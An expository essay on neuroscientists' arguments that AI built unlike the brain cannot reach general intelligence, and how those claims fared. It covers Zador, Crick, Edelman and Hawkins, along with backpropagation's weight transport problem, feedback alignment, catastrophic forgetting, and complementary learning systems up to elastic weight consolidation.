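# Neuroscientists' claims that brain-unlike architectures cannot reach general intelligence, and how they fared

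## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units, an arrangement that early researchers borrowed from the brain. Most artificial intelligence (AI) today is built on them. Since the late 1980s, some neuroscientists have argued that these networks lack something essential that brains have, and so will fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people do.

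*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) contains the strongest form of the argument. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought it unlikely that an intelligent machine could run on principles very different from a brain's. He wrote that people ask such a machine for a specialised set of things that humans happen to do, not for general abilities, and he considered this target so narrow that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it".

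This reasoning has a gap, because a narrow target can still be reached in several ways. Zador notes in the same paper that a network with enough adjustable parameters can fit any function, so a machine quite unlike a brain could in principle produce human behaviour. His claim makes more sense as a practical one about how much data and searching a machine would need if it started without the structure that animals inherit through their genes.

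### How artificial networks work

The standard unit is the point neuron. It takes in numbers *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, multiplies each by a weight that sets how much that input counts, adds up the results and passes the sum through one simple function *f*:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

Here *b* is a constant that shifts the unit's threshold. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 3 and −1, and *b* = 0, the sum is 1. If *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the output is also 1. The unit does no other computation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* traces the idea to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off.

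Training a network means finding good weights. With many layers of units it is hard to tell which of the weights caused a mistake, and backpropagation is the method that solves this problem. The program compares the network's output with the desired one, which gives an error *E*. It then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much *E* would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

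*w ← w − η ∂E/∂w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published an influential paper on the method in 1986. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT, use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and tags it with its position in the text. Its central operation, attention, scores how strongly each token relates to the others and uses those scores to mix information between them. In "the nurse gave the boy his coat", a well-trained model can link "his" to "boy". After many layers of this, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

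Developers train a language model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score for the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since about 2024 developers have usually added a substantial stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they also give their models tools, such as the ability to run code.

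In-context learning involves no training in this sense. If a user defines three invented words at the start of a conversation, the model can use them correctly a few lines later, although none of its weights has changed. In a new conversation without the definitions, it cannot use the words correctly.

### How they differ from a brain

In *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano described how far the transformer has moved from its origins. A decade ago researchers expected the most from recurrent networks, in which connections loop back so that activity carries over from one moment to the next, as it does in the brain. The transformer has no such loops. It has no activity between steps, and its working memory is outside the network, in the growing text. Buonomano also distinguishes the transformer's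 attention from biological attention. Cognitive neuroscientists use the word to mean a selective adjustment of processing, driven by expectation or will, whereas the transformer multiplies two sets of activity by each other, which would be awkward to do with neurons.

The critics have built their arguments on six differences in particular.

| | Brain | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Connections strengthen or weaken with use | Backpropagation adjusts all weights from one overall error |
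| Unit | A living cell with branching inputs, its own chemistry and variable firing rates | A point neuron |
| Recurrence | Loops keep activity going in continuous time | Activity runs one way through the layers, in separate steps |
| Weights in use | Connections go on changing throughout life | Weights stay fixed after training; the model adapts only in context |
| Body | Senses and muscles in constant contact with the world | Text, often images, and whatever tools the developer connects |
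| Needs | Hunger, temperature, danger and other demands that compete | No internal state that the model must regulate to survive |

Energy use also comes up often. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) puts the energy used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so it could run for more than 5,000 years on that amount. It is unclear, though, whether the brain's total should include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it. Either way, the gap is in efficiency, and it would limit what machines can do only if the energy they needed became too expensive.

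### Three strengths of the claim

Arguments from the brain come in three strengths, and evidence for a weaker one often passes for evidence for a stronger one.

The mildest version of the claim is that brains contain useful ideas for AI. The 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues mostly argues for this version. Its 27 signatories asked for investment in "NeuroAI", research that uses the study of brains to improve machines. They cited two past successes. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, owe their layout to work on the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning grew out of research on animals. A long run of advances that owe nothing to neuroscience, together with brain-inspired additions that bring no gain, would count against the mild claim. Some evidence points that way. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, a perspective in the journal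 *Biological Cybernetics*, examined the historical claims and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. However, Quanta Magazine reports preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University in which artificial neurons that fire at different rates improved learning. The mild claim is very hard to refute because one useful borrowing is enough to support it. It also predicts little about whether machines without such borrowings will reach AGI.

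A bolder claim is that present methods will stop improving before they reach some named ability. In 2019 Zador wrote that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and that merely scaling up current approaches did not appear likely to change this. Such a claim fails if a machine does the named thing by the methods the critic had in mind, but it can be hard to establish afterwards which methods those were. Zador was writing mostly about supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and he mentioned a system trained on more than ten million labelled questions. He also wrote that a powerful algorithm for learning without labels, if one existed, would lay the foundation for a new generation of networks. Language models are pretrained on text without human labels, so one can describe them either as a scaled-up version of the approaches he doubted or as the kind of algorithm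 he said would lay the foundation for new networks. A fair test has to go by what the critic wrote at the time.

Only the strongest claim makes a brain-like design a condition of success. Zador's sentence is one example. Another is the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger's view, as summarized in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), that nothing close to human-like intelligence is possible without a built-in process of growth, like the one by which DNA gives rise to a brain. A single machine that is clearly unlike a brain and does the full range of human cognitive tasks would refute the claim. Failures by existing machines cannot prove it, because the next design might succeed.

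The word "similarly" weakens the strongest claim. All artificial neural networks store what they learn in the strengths of connections, as brains do, so a defender could always call a successful machine brain-like after the event. Experts also disagree about how much the transformer resembles the brain. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attention-based networks were loosely inspired by attention in the brain, a resemblance that Buonomano plays down. But Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers bear "very little resemblance" to anything he expects to find in a brain. This remark is useful for testing the claim because he could not easily call a transformer brain-like if one did everything a person can do.

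### Aeroplanes and birds

The usual reply to the neuroscientists is that engineers achieved flight without copying birds, so AI researchers may achieve intelligence without copying brains. Zador argued in 2019 that this comparison mistakes the goal of AI. An aeroplane flies faster, higher and further than a bird and carries far more, but it cannot dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree onto a mouse. This does not matter in aviation, because engineers were not trying to build a bird. But AI researchers, he argued, measure success by how well a system matches human abilities, so their goal is equivalent to building one. Zador and colleagues repeated this argument in their 2022 paper and added that the pioneers of aviation did study birds.

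The answer does not establish the strongest claim, that no architecture unlike the brain can reach general intelligence. It shows that one design unlike a bird cannot do some of what birds do, but not that every such design must fall short. A machine that performed all the human tasks in a very different way from humans would still have general intelligence.

Zador gave Middlebrooks a better reason to care how a machine does its work. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than people do but occasionally run down a child whom any human driver would have seen. Zador thinks people would hesitate to adopt such a car, so a machine's mistakes have to resemble ours, which requires it to work as much like us as possible. This may well be right, but it is an argument about which machines people will accept, and it could hold even if brain-unlike machines reach AGI.

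SBU News' *Mind Brain Lecture* reports that in a later lecture at Stony Brook University he made a different point about aeroplanes, that a century of improvement does not mean they will ever fly to the moon. This is a reasonable argument that present methods will stall, but it does not support the view that only a brain-like machine can reach general intelligence, since the rockets that reached the moon resemble birds even less than aeroplanes do.

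### Four possible outcomes

Set against what machines later did, a claim can come out in one of four ways.

The claim is *contradicted* if a system of the kind the critic doubted does what the critic said it would not. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, Zador was insisting to people at DeepMind and Google that no language model would be any good without grounding, a connection between words and experience of the physical world. "Yes, I was wrong," he told Middlebrooks. He had a test question about the trouble with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed it, and GPT-4 answered it at length. Zador still holds that language is only a small part of what brains do, and the episode does not contradict that view.

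A claim is *still standing* if nobody has shown a machine doing the thing it supposedly can't do. One candidate is Zador's claim, in his Transmitter essay *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, that no AI system can stalk an antelope or spin a web. A single robot that did either would refute it. Survival is weak evidence for a claim when hardly anyone has tried to refute it, as is probably the case with stalking antelopes.

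Sometimes the network alone fails and developers supply what it lacks from outside, so the objection is *met by an added component*. In The Transmitter, Buonomano gives the example of asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada. ChatGPT cannot do this by itself, because a transformer has no means of telling time, but it can if it runs a short program. In such cases the objection holds for the network but not for the whole system, and how much that matters depends on which of the two the original claim was about.

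Finally, a claim may be *not testable as stated*. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that today's algorithms "do not understand anything." He added that a maggot knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does. Unless Cobb specifies something a machine could do only if it understood, no performance counts against his claim. Zador's spaghetti question did specify such a task, and the result went against him.

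### Intelligence and consciousness

Many statements that machines will "never" match us are about consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, rather than intelligence. Buonomano sees no reason why intelligence should need a brain, but he doubts that ordinary digital computers can be sentient. To illustrate why, he supposes that someone claims a network running on such a computer is conscious, and that an operator slows the machine's clock to one cycle a year. He asks whether the network would then be frozen in a single subjective state for a year.

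Buonomano reads most theories of consciousness as tying it to brain activity that flows continuously through time, so they seem to rule out consciousness in machines that move in discrete steps. He names integrated information theory as an exception. It equates consciousness with a measure of how far a system's present state constrains its past and future. Buonomano rejects the theory, partly because its mathematics covers only systems that move in discrete steps, while the brain changes continuously.

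If he is right on both counts, a machine could do all the cognitive work that people do without feeling anything. General intelligence is about what a system can do, so a critic who denies that machines can be conscious is making a prediction about AGI only if they also claim that the performance depends on feeling, as some neuroscientists do.

### Who counts as a neuroscientist

Zador and Buonomano plainly count as neuroscientists, since they have spent their careers studying nervous systems, in living tissue or in models. Three of the best-known participants in the debate are borderline cases. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, is a cognitive scientist who has worked mainly on language and the mind, and much less on neurons. Jeff Hawkins is an engineer who made his name in handheld computers before turning to theories of the neocortex. He holds that nobody will build fully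 intelligent machines before understanding how the human brain works. He co-authored the 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues and declared his company, Numenta, as a competing interest. Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience but is known chiefly as the head of the AI company DeepMind.

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are computer scientists, signed the same paper, so signing a neuroscientific manifesto does not show that someone is a neuroscientist. Whether Hassabis and Marcus count as neuroscientists affects any tally of how well neuroscientists have forecast AI, because Hassabis built his company on neural networks while Marcus spent the same years arguing that they would disappoint.

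## Objections to backpropagation as unlike the brain, 1989 to 2016

Neural networks came back into fashion after 1986, when researchers showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers, the ones between input and output. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had by then turned to brain research. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but complained that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

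Crick doubted that the brain could learn by backpropagation. In a neuron, signals run from the cell body along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, where it meets other cells. Backpropagation seemed to need information to travel quickly back up the axon, which he thought highly unlikely. He also objected that a unit in networks trained this way could excite some units and inhibit others, whereas a cortical neuron generally does one or the other.

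Neither of Crick's objections implies that the networks would fail as machines, so his article contains no forecast about AI that could be tested against later machines. He regarded building a useful device as engineering and understanding the brain as science, and his complaint was about the science. He had co-written a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that launched the revival of neural networks. In an interview published by Web of Stories, he called this style of computing "more brain-like" than the ordinary kind and thought that ideas based on it would probably become increasingly useful, though nobody could be sure.

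### Edelman's forecast

Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, believed that the brain, like the immune system, works by selection. In "Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence", written for a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence, he and George Reeke listed several unbiological features of the networks of the day. Some networks used connections that carried signals equally in both directions, while synapses carry them one way. Some retrieved a memory by settling into a stable state, but a brain's input keeps changing and gives it no time to settle. Others learned while the program held their output at the desired value, but generally nobody can impose an animal's movements on it from outside. Only the last of these objections carries over to language models, because a transformer has neither two-way connections nor a settling phase.

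Reeke and Edelman cared more about where categories come from. They wrote that AI researchers assumed the world comes already divided into objects and events. Reeke and Edelman thought that each animal has to construct its own categories, and that a programmer who supplies them has done the part of the work that requires intelligence. They doubted that training could solve this problem. Everyday situations contain exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, so the possibility of giving a network common sense by training "appears to recede forever into the distance".

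In Reeke and Edelman's theory, the brain forms a large and varied stock of neuronal groups before it has any experience, and experience then strengthens the groups whose responses prove useful. They tested the idea on Darwin III, a simulated creature with a movable eye and a jointed arm. The program strengthened a connection when the cells at both ends were active enough. Built-in values, such as a preference for seeing something over seeing nothing, influenced which changes it made. Darwin III learned to follow moving objects with its eye and to reach for them. Reeke and Edelman conceded that ordinary engineering could produce a better tracker, but the same networks could also learn other tasks.

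They concluded that "AI will eventually be achieved only in non-von Neumann systems", meaning hardware based on selection that, unlike ordinary computers, would work without programs. They added that programs and intelligence based on communication could come later.

Reeke and Edelman's claim about hardware has not been refuted, since researchers do not agree that any machine has general intelligence. Their pessimism about training has fared worse. GPT-4, which ran on conventional digital chips, could explain the trouble with spaghetti shoelaces although nobody had written a rule for the case. Models trained mostly on text also became skilled with language without first learning to find their way about the world. Reeke and Edelman were right that no programmer could list all the exceptions and that a system would have to learn from exposure, but they did not foresee how much of that exposure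 could come from text.

The critics disagreed with one another. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported that Crick had told a San Diego audience that *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman's book on his theory, made misleading claims for itself.

### Hawkins on time and feedback

Jeff Hawkins brought a related argument to a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He thought a model of intelligence should include time, feedback and the anatomy of the cortex, and that the usual neural network neglected all three. He did not count backpropagation as feedback, because errors travel backwards only during training. Once the network is in use, its signals travel only forwards.

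Hawkins proposed that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. The testable predictions in the book's appendix are about the brain, such as that cells in all areas of the cortex, including the primary sensory areas, will become more active in anticipation of an event. He also denied that greater computing power would make computers intelligent, and he expected success to come from the principles of the cortex. But he named no task that other methods would fail at, so his claim about machines is not testable as stated. Language models complicate his claim because they learn by predicting sequences, much as he said the cortex does, but with a learning rule and a one-way design that he thought inadequate.

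### The weight transport problem

The most precise objection to backpropagation concerns the information that a synapse would need in order to learn. According to *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021), Stephen Grossberg identified the difficulty in 1987 and called it the weight transport problem. A network with three layers is enough to show it. Suppose there is one input *x*, two hidden units and one output *y*, and that each unit simply passes on its weighted sum:

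*h₁ = a₁x,  h₂ = a₂x,  y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂*

Let *x* = 1, *a₁* = *a₂* = 1, *v₁* = 2 and *v₂* = −1. The output is then 1. If the desired output is 3, the difference *e* is −2, and the goal of training is to reduce *E = e²/2*.

The output weights are easy to correct. The slope of *E* with respect to *v₁* is *e·h₁*, the error of the receiving cell multiplied by the activity arriving at the synapse. A synapse could plausibly have access to both.

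For the hidden weights the slopes are

*∂E/∂a₁ = e·v₁·x = −4*  and  *∂E/∂a₂ = e·v₂·x = 2*

so *a₁* should rise and *a₂* should fall. The two hidden units have behaved identically so far, and only *v₁* and *v₂* reveal that they need opposite corrections. But the synapse that holds *a₁* cannot read *v₁*, which is the strength of a different synapse, at the far end of the axon. A brain could send the error back through a second set of connections, but these would need the same strengths as the forward ones and would have to change whenever they did. In a larger network, where *W* is the whole table of forward weights, the backward pass uses its transpose *Wᵀ*, the same numbers read in the opposite direction.

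The cortex does not seem to meet this requirement. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that pairs of neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, and that the two connections do not match precisely in strength or even in sign. Backpropagation also requires the whole network to be synchronized, while the cortex runs continuously without a common clock.

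The networks' builders knew about the problem. David Rumelhart, one of the inventors of modern backpropagation, and David Zipser suggested separate feedback connections that would receive the same changes as the forward ones. If both sets start out equal, this is equivalent to backpropagation. But as *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* points out, the two sets then stay equal, which is the implausible symmetry the proposal was meant to remove.

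### AlexNet and the monkey's visual cortex

In 2012 a network trained by backpropagation won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described the network, which became known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million adjustable weights and learned from about 1.2 million labelled images. Programs could make five guesses per image, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

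AlexNet showed that a network could perform excellently on a hard perceptual task without being faithful to neurons. It did not answer Crick's objection, since it was no more faithful to them than the networks of 1989. Weight transport limits living tissue but not computers, because the program that updates *a₁* can look up *v₁* in memory like any other number. Concluding that backpropagation will disappoint because the brain cannot learn this way requires assuming that the brain's own rule is the best one, or the only one that works, and Crick gave no argument for that assumption.

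Later comparisons suggest that backpropagation outperforms biologically plausible learning rules, at least on the tasks researchers use to test networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, reports that each biologically plausible alternative usually gives up some scale, depth, performance or generality. Part of backpropagation's lead comes from its good fit with existing computer hardware, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the learning rule. A brain-like rule might also do better in other respects, such as avoiding catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on something new.

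People had labelled every picture AlexNet learned from, so a defender of Edelman could fairly say in 2012 that it did not make its own categories. That objection has become weaker since, because DINOv3, a recent vision model, learns without labels. One copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that DINOv3's internal activity predicts human brain responses to photographs.

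Researchers were already comparing trained networks with real neurons in Crick's time. He cited a 1988 study in which Zipser and Richard Andersen trained a network to locate objects and found hidden units that behaved like cells in a monkey's parietal cortex. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues took this approach much further in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They tested many candidate networks on recognising objects and compared them with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. The better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses, although nobody had designed the networks to match neural data. *STSBench*, a recent paper on the visual cortex, describes the work as a landmark.

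This persuaded many neuroscientists that deep networks were useful models of the brain, which Crick had said most networks were not. But the evidence concerns what a network ends up representing, and gives little information about how the brain learns it. Later work has also qualified the match between a network's layers and the brain's visual areas. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain scans and found that a network could predict activity in these areas without reproducing their sequence.

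### Learning with random feedback

The weight transport problem turned out to be less severe than it had looked. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced the backward copies of the weights with fixed random numbers, and their networks still learned. They called the method feedback alignment.

In the example above, suppose the feedback weights are *b₁* = 0.5 and *b₂* = 1. The feedback to the second hidden unit now has the wrong sign, so *a₂* rises when it should fall. Even so, with a step size of 0.1 and every weight updated together, four steps bring the output from 1 to about 2.66. Four steps that changed only the output weights would bring it to about 2.18, so the random signals help the hidden layer. Backpropagation is faster and reaches 2.90 in two steps.

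The method works because the forward weights come to resemble the random ones. Each update moves the hidden weights along the direction of *b*, forwards or backwards depending on the error, and *c* is the net distance moved so far. The output weights learn from hidden activity, so each of their updates includes a step along *b* equal to *c* times the latest change in *c*. When the changes are small, these steps add up to about *c²/2*, which is positive whatever the signs of the errors. In the example, *v₂* rises from −1 to about −0.38, towards the positive sign of *b₂*. As the two sets of weights align, the random feedback produces more accurate updates to the hidden weights.

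In an earlier version of the paper, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), Lillicrap and his co-authors said feedback alignment was as fast and accurate as backpropagation. But *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) cites 2018 tests in which feedback alignment and other biologically plausible designs failed as networks became deeper.

Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, also found that feedback alignment performed poorly on hard visual tasks. They proposed a circuit called a "weight mirror", which lets the feedback path learn suitable weights without copying the forward ones. It did almost as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. A brain could therefore get much of the benefit of backpropagation without copying weights, although this does not establish that any brain does so.

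### Whether the brain uses backpropagation after all

Many researchers still agree with Crick about the biology. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible". Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, and the Astera Institute, blames Crick's article for what he considers a lasting and mistaken belief that the brain cannot do anything equivalent to backpropagation.

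In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) reverses the old argument. He reasons that the neocortex must approximate backpropagation, because only backpropagation has been shown to scale towards human-level ability. Most neuroscientists instead favour Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen when the cells they join are active together, as in Darwin III. This rule picks up local regularities, but O'Reilly sees no reason to think it could train a deep network. But his premise is about engineering, and evolution may have found a method that engineers have not.

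In O'Reilly's theory, the same neurons first represent a prediction and then, a fraction of a second later, the outcome. The change in their activity serves as the error, so the brain needs no separate cells to carry it. He cites an experiment on neurons in a dish that supports one part of this. Experimenters drove connected cells for 200 milliseconds, in some cases changing the rate halfway through. Connections strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 hertz and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. They did not change when it stayed at 50, although a simple Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening there. The experiment tested how single connections change and did not show errors passing from one brain area to another.

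Evidence from living animals has strengthened the case that neurons receive individual instructive signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display and a reward. The mouse earned the reward by raising activity in one group and lowering it in the other, so the experimenters knew how each neuron's activity had to change. As the mice improved, the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. When the team suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn, according to the team's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

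This counts against the view that the cortex learns only from chemicals such as dopamine, which send the same signal to a great many cells. It does not favor backpropagation over other learning algorithms that give each unit its own signal, and it does not show how the brain computes those signals. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) describe one possible mechanism in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which simulates a cortical circuit where dedicated error neurons carry out backpropagation. O'Reilly doubts that the cortex keeps error cells and their pathways so separate.

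In the most direct comparison with the human brain, Raugel and colleagues computed the error signals that backpropagation produces inside DINOv3 and seven other vision models, then tested whether those signals predicted brain activity recorded while people viewed photographs. The signals did, even after the researchers accounted for what the networks' forward activity already explained. But backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first, after the forward pass, so its traces should appear in that order. In DINOv3, the signals from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment, and their arrangement across the cortex did not fit backpropagation either. The researchers suspect that brains and deep networks arrive at similar representations by different means. However, a brain that used backpropagation to learn from different errors than these models do might not show the expected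 order, and the researchers describe the question as unresolved.

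## Catastrophic forgetting and the need for two memory systems, from 1989

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a weakness that affected how well neural networks performed, a question Crick's objections to backpropagation had left open. They showed that a network could lose almost all of its earlier learning, a problem they called catastrophic interference and that is also known as catastrophic forgetting.

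*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add two. After five rounds of the new training, the network got 20 per cent of the old sums right. After ten rounds it got 1 per cent right, and by the fifteenth it got none.

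People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned pairs of words and then learned new partners for the same first words (say, "locomotive" with "dishtowel" on one list and with "banana" on the next). After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, and it lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

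### Why one network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores everything in the same weights. Suppose a unit has two inputs and the output *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, and both weights start at zero. It first learns to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and training settles on *w₁ = w₂* = 0.5. It then learns to output 0 when only the first input is 1. This lowers *w₁* to 0 and leaves *w₂* unchanged, so the unit now outputs 0.5 for the first pattern instead of 1. Training that alternates between the two patterns would find *w₁* = 0 and *w₂* = 1, which give the right output for both, but training on the second pattern alone stops changing the weights once that pattern is right.

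Networks sometimes forget less than they appear to. French reports that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, although researchers later found cases where it could not.

The obvious remedy is to make different memories use different units. French tried this in the early 1990s with a method that left only a few hidden units strongly active for each pattern. His networks forgot much less, as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But reducing the overlap between memories also makes a network worse at generalising. A network trained on facts about robins can make correct predictions about sparrows only because the two share units, and therefore weights.

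### The theory of two learning systems

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this trade-off by dividing learning between two systems. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a much smaller structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores individual events quickly. O'Reilly now argues that the neocortex approximates backpropagation.

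The theory explained a puzzling kind of memory loss. In the 1950s a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM had profound difficulty remembering new events and had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. In some other patients the loss reached back 15 years or more. Animal experiments showed the same pattern over shorter periods. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. Ordinary decay would have weakened the older memories, so something must have made them independent of the hippocampus over time.

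In McClelland and colleagues' account, the hippocampus first records an event as activity in a small proportion of its cells, so the patterns for even similar events overlap little. During rest and sleep, it reactivates the event's pattern, and its connections to the neocortex recreate the event there. Each replay trains the neocortex by slightly changing its connections. Because replays of one event are mixed with replays of others and with new experience, the process resembles the alternating training that preserved both patterns in the example above.

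The best evidence for replay at the time came from rats. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once and found that cells that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it slept beforehand. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged there was little direct evidence that these replays reached the neocortex.

They gave two reasons why the neocortex has to learn slowly. One is statistical. Suppose a weight *w* is supposed to track the average of some quantity *a* that varies from one experience to the next, and that it changes after each experience by

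*Δw = ε(a − w)*

With *ε* = 1, the weight copies the latest experience, while with *ε* = 0.01 it averages over roughly the last hundred, which gives a far better estimate of what the world is usually like. The other reason for small steps is that the right change to one weight depends on the values of the others, as the weight transport example showed for *a₁* and *v₁*. If many weights take large steps at once, each step makes the calculations for the others inaccurate.

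### The penguin test

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the danger of fast learning with a network designed by David Rumelhart. The network had learned facts about plants and animals, for example that robins can fly and salmon can swim. The researchers then taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly.

Focused training used only the facts about penguins. The network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent even plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Interleaved training mixed the same facts with the old ones, at the same learning rate. The network took much longer to learn about penguins, but its knowledge of other species barely suffered.

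The authors thought real brains showed the same effect. They cited unpublished work by Michael Merzenich in which highly repetitive movements made the responses of neurons in sensory cortex less distinct and led to a loss of coordination. Practising a mixture of exercises corrected the problem.

But a hippocampus does not protect every kind of learning. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second delay as if they had never learned it. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that people also show catastrophic interference when they learn movements, but only under some conditions. The human result is compatible with the theory, since patients with hippocampal damage still learn skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. If these skills do not depend on the hippocampus,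 it may not be able to protect them.

### From a theory of the brain to a claim about machines

The 1995 paper used artificial networks to explain the brain and made no forecast about AI. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland extended the theory to machines in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). They wrote that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". They argued that a slow system alone could not learn from a single experience, such as meeting a lion at a watering hole, while a fast system alone would run out of capacity and miss what similar experiences have in common. They also described continual learning, the ability to learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones, as a prerequisite for artificial agents that people would consider truly intelligent.

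The same paper softened the original theory. Rats spent weeks learning which of six flavours marked food at which place in an arena. They then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena could not do this. Similarly, a simulated network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, but needed slow, interleaved training to learn about one that swam and could not fly. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the neocortex has to learn slowly only when new information conflicts with what it already knows.

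They also pointed to DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which had learned to play many Atari video games at a human level. It stored its recent play and trained on random samples from that store. Without the store, its performance fell to at most about 30 per cent of the normal level. Kumaran told R&D World that the theory had inspired parts of the design. But the store mainly stabilised learning within a single game, and another DeepMind team soon found that it did not enable one network to learn ten games in turn.

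### Elastic weight consolidation

That team included Kumaran and Hassabis. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier" to AGI. They considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old experiences would have to grow with each one. They looked instead to changes in individual synapses. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines that receive input on its neurons grow larger and stay that way for months. If experimenters erase those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

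Their method, elastic weight consolidation, similarly makes important weights harder to change. While the network learns a new task B after an old task A, training minimises

*L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²*

Here *L_B* is the error on the new task, *θᵢ* is a weight and *θ\*ᵢ* is its value after task A. *Fᵢ* measures how sharply performance on task A depends on that weight, and *λ* sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

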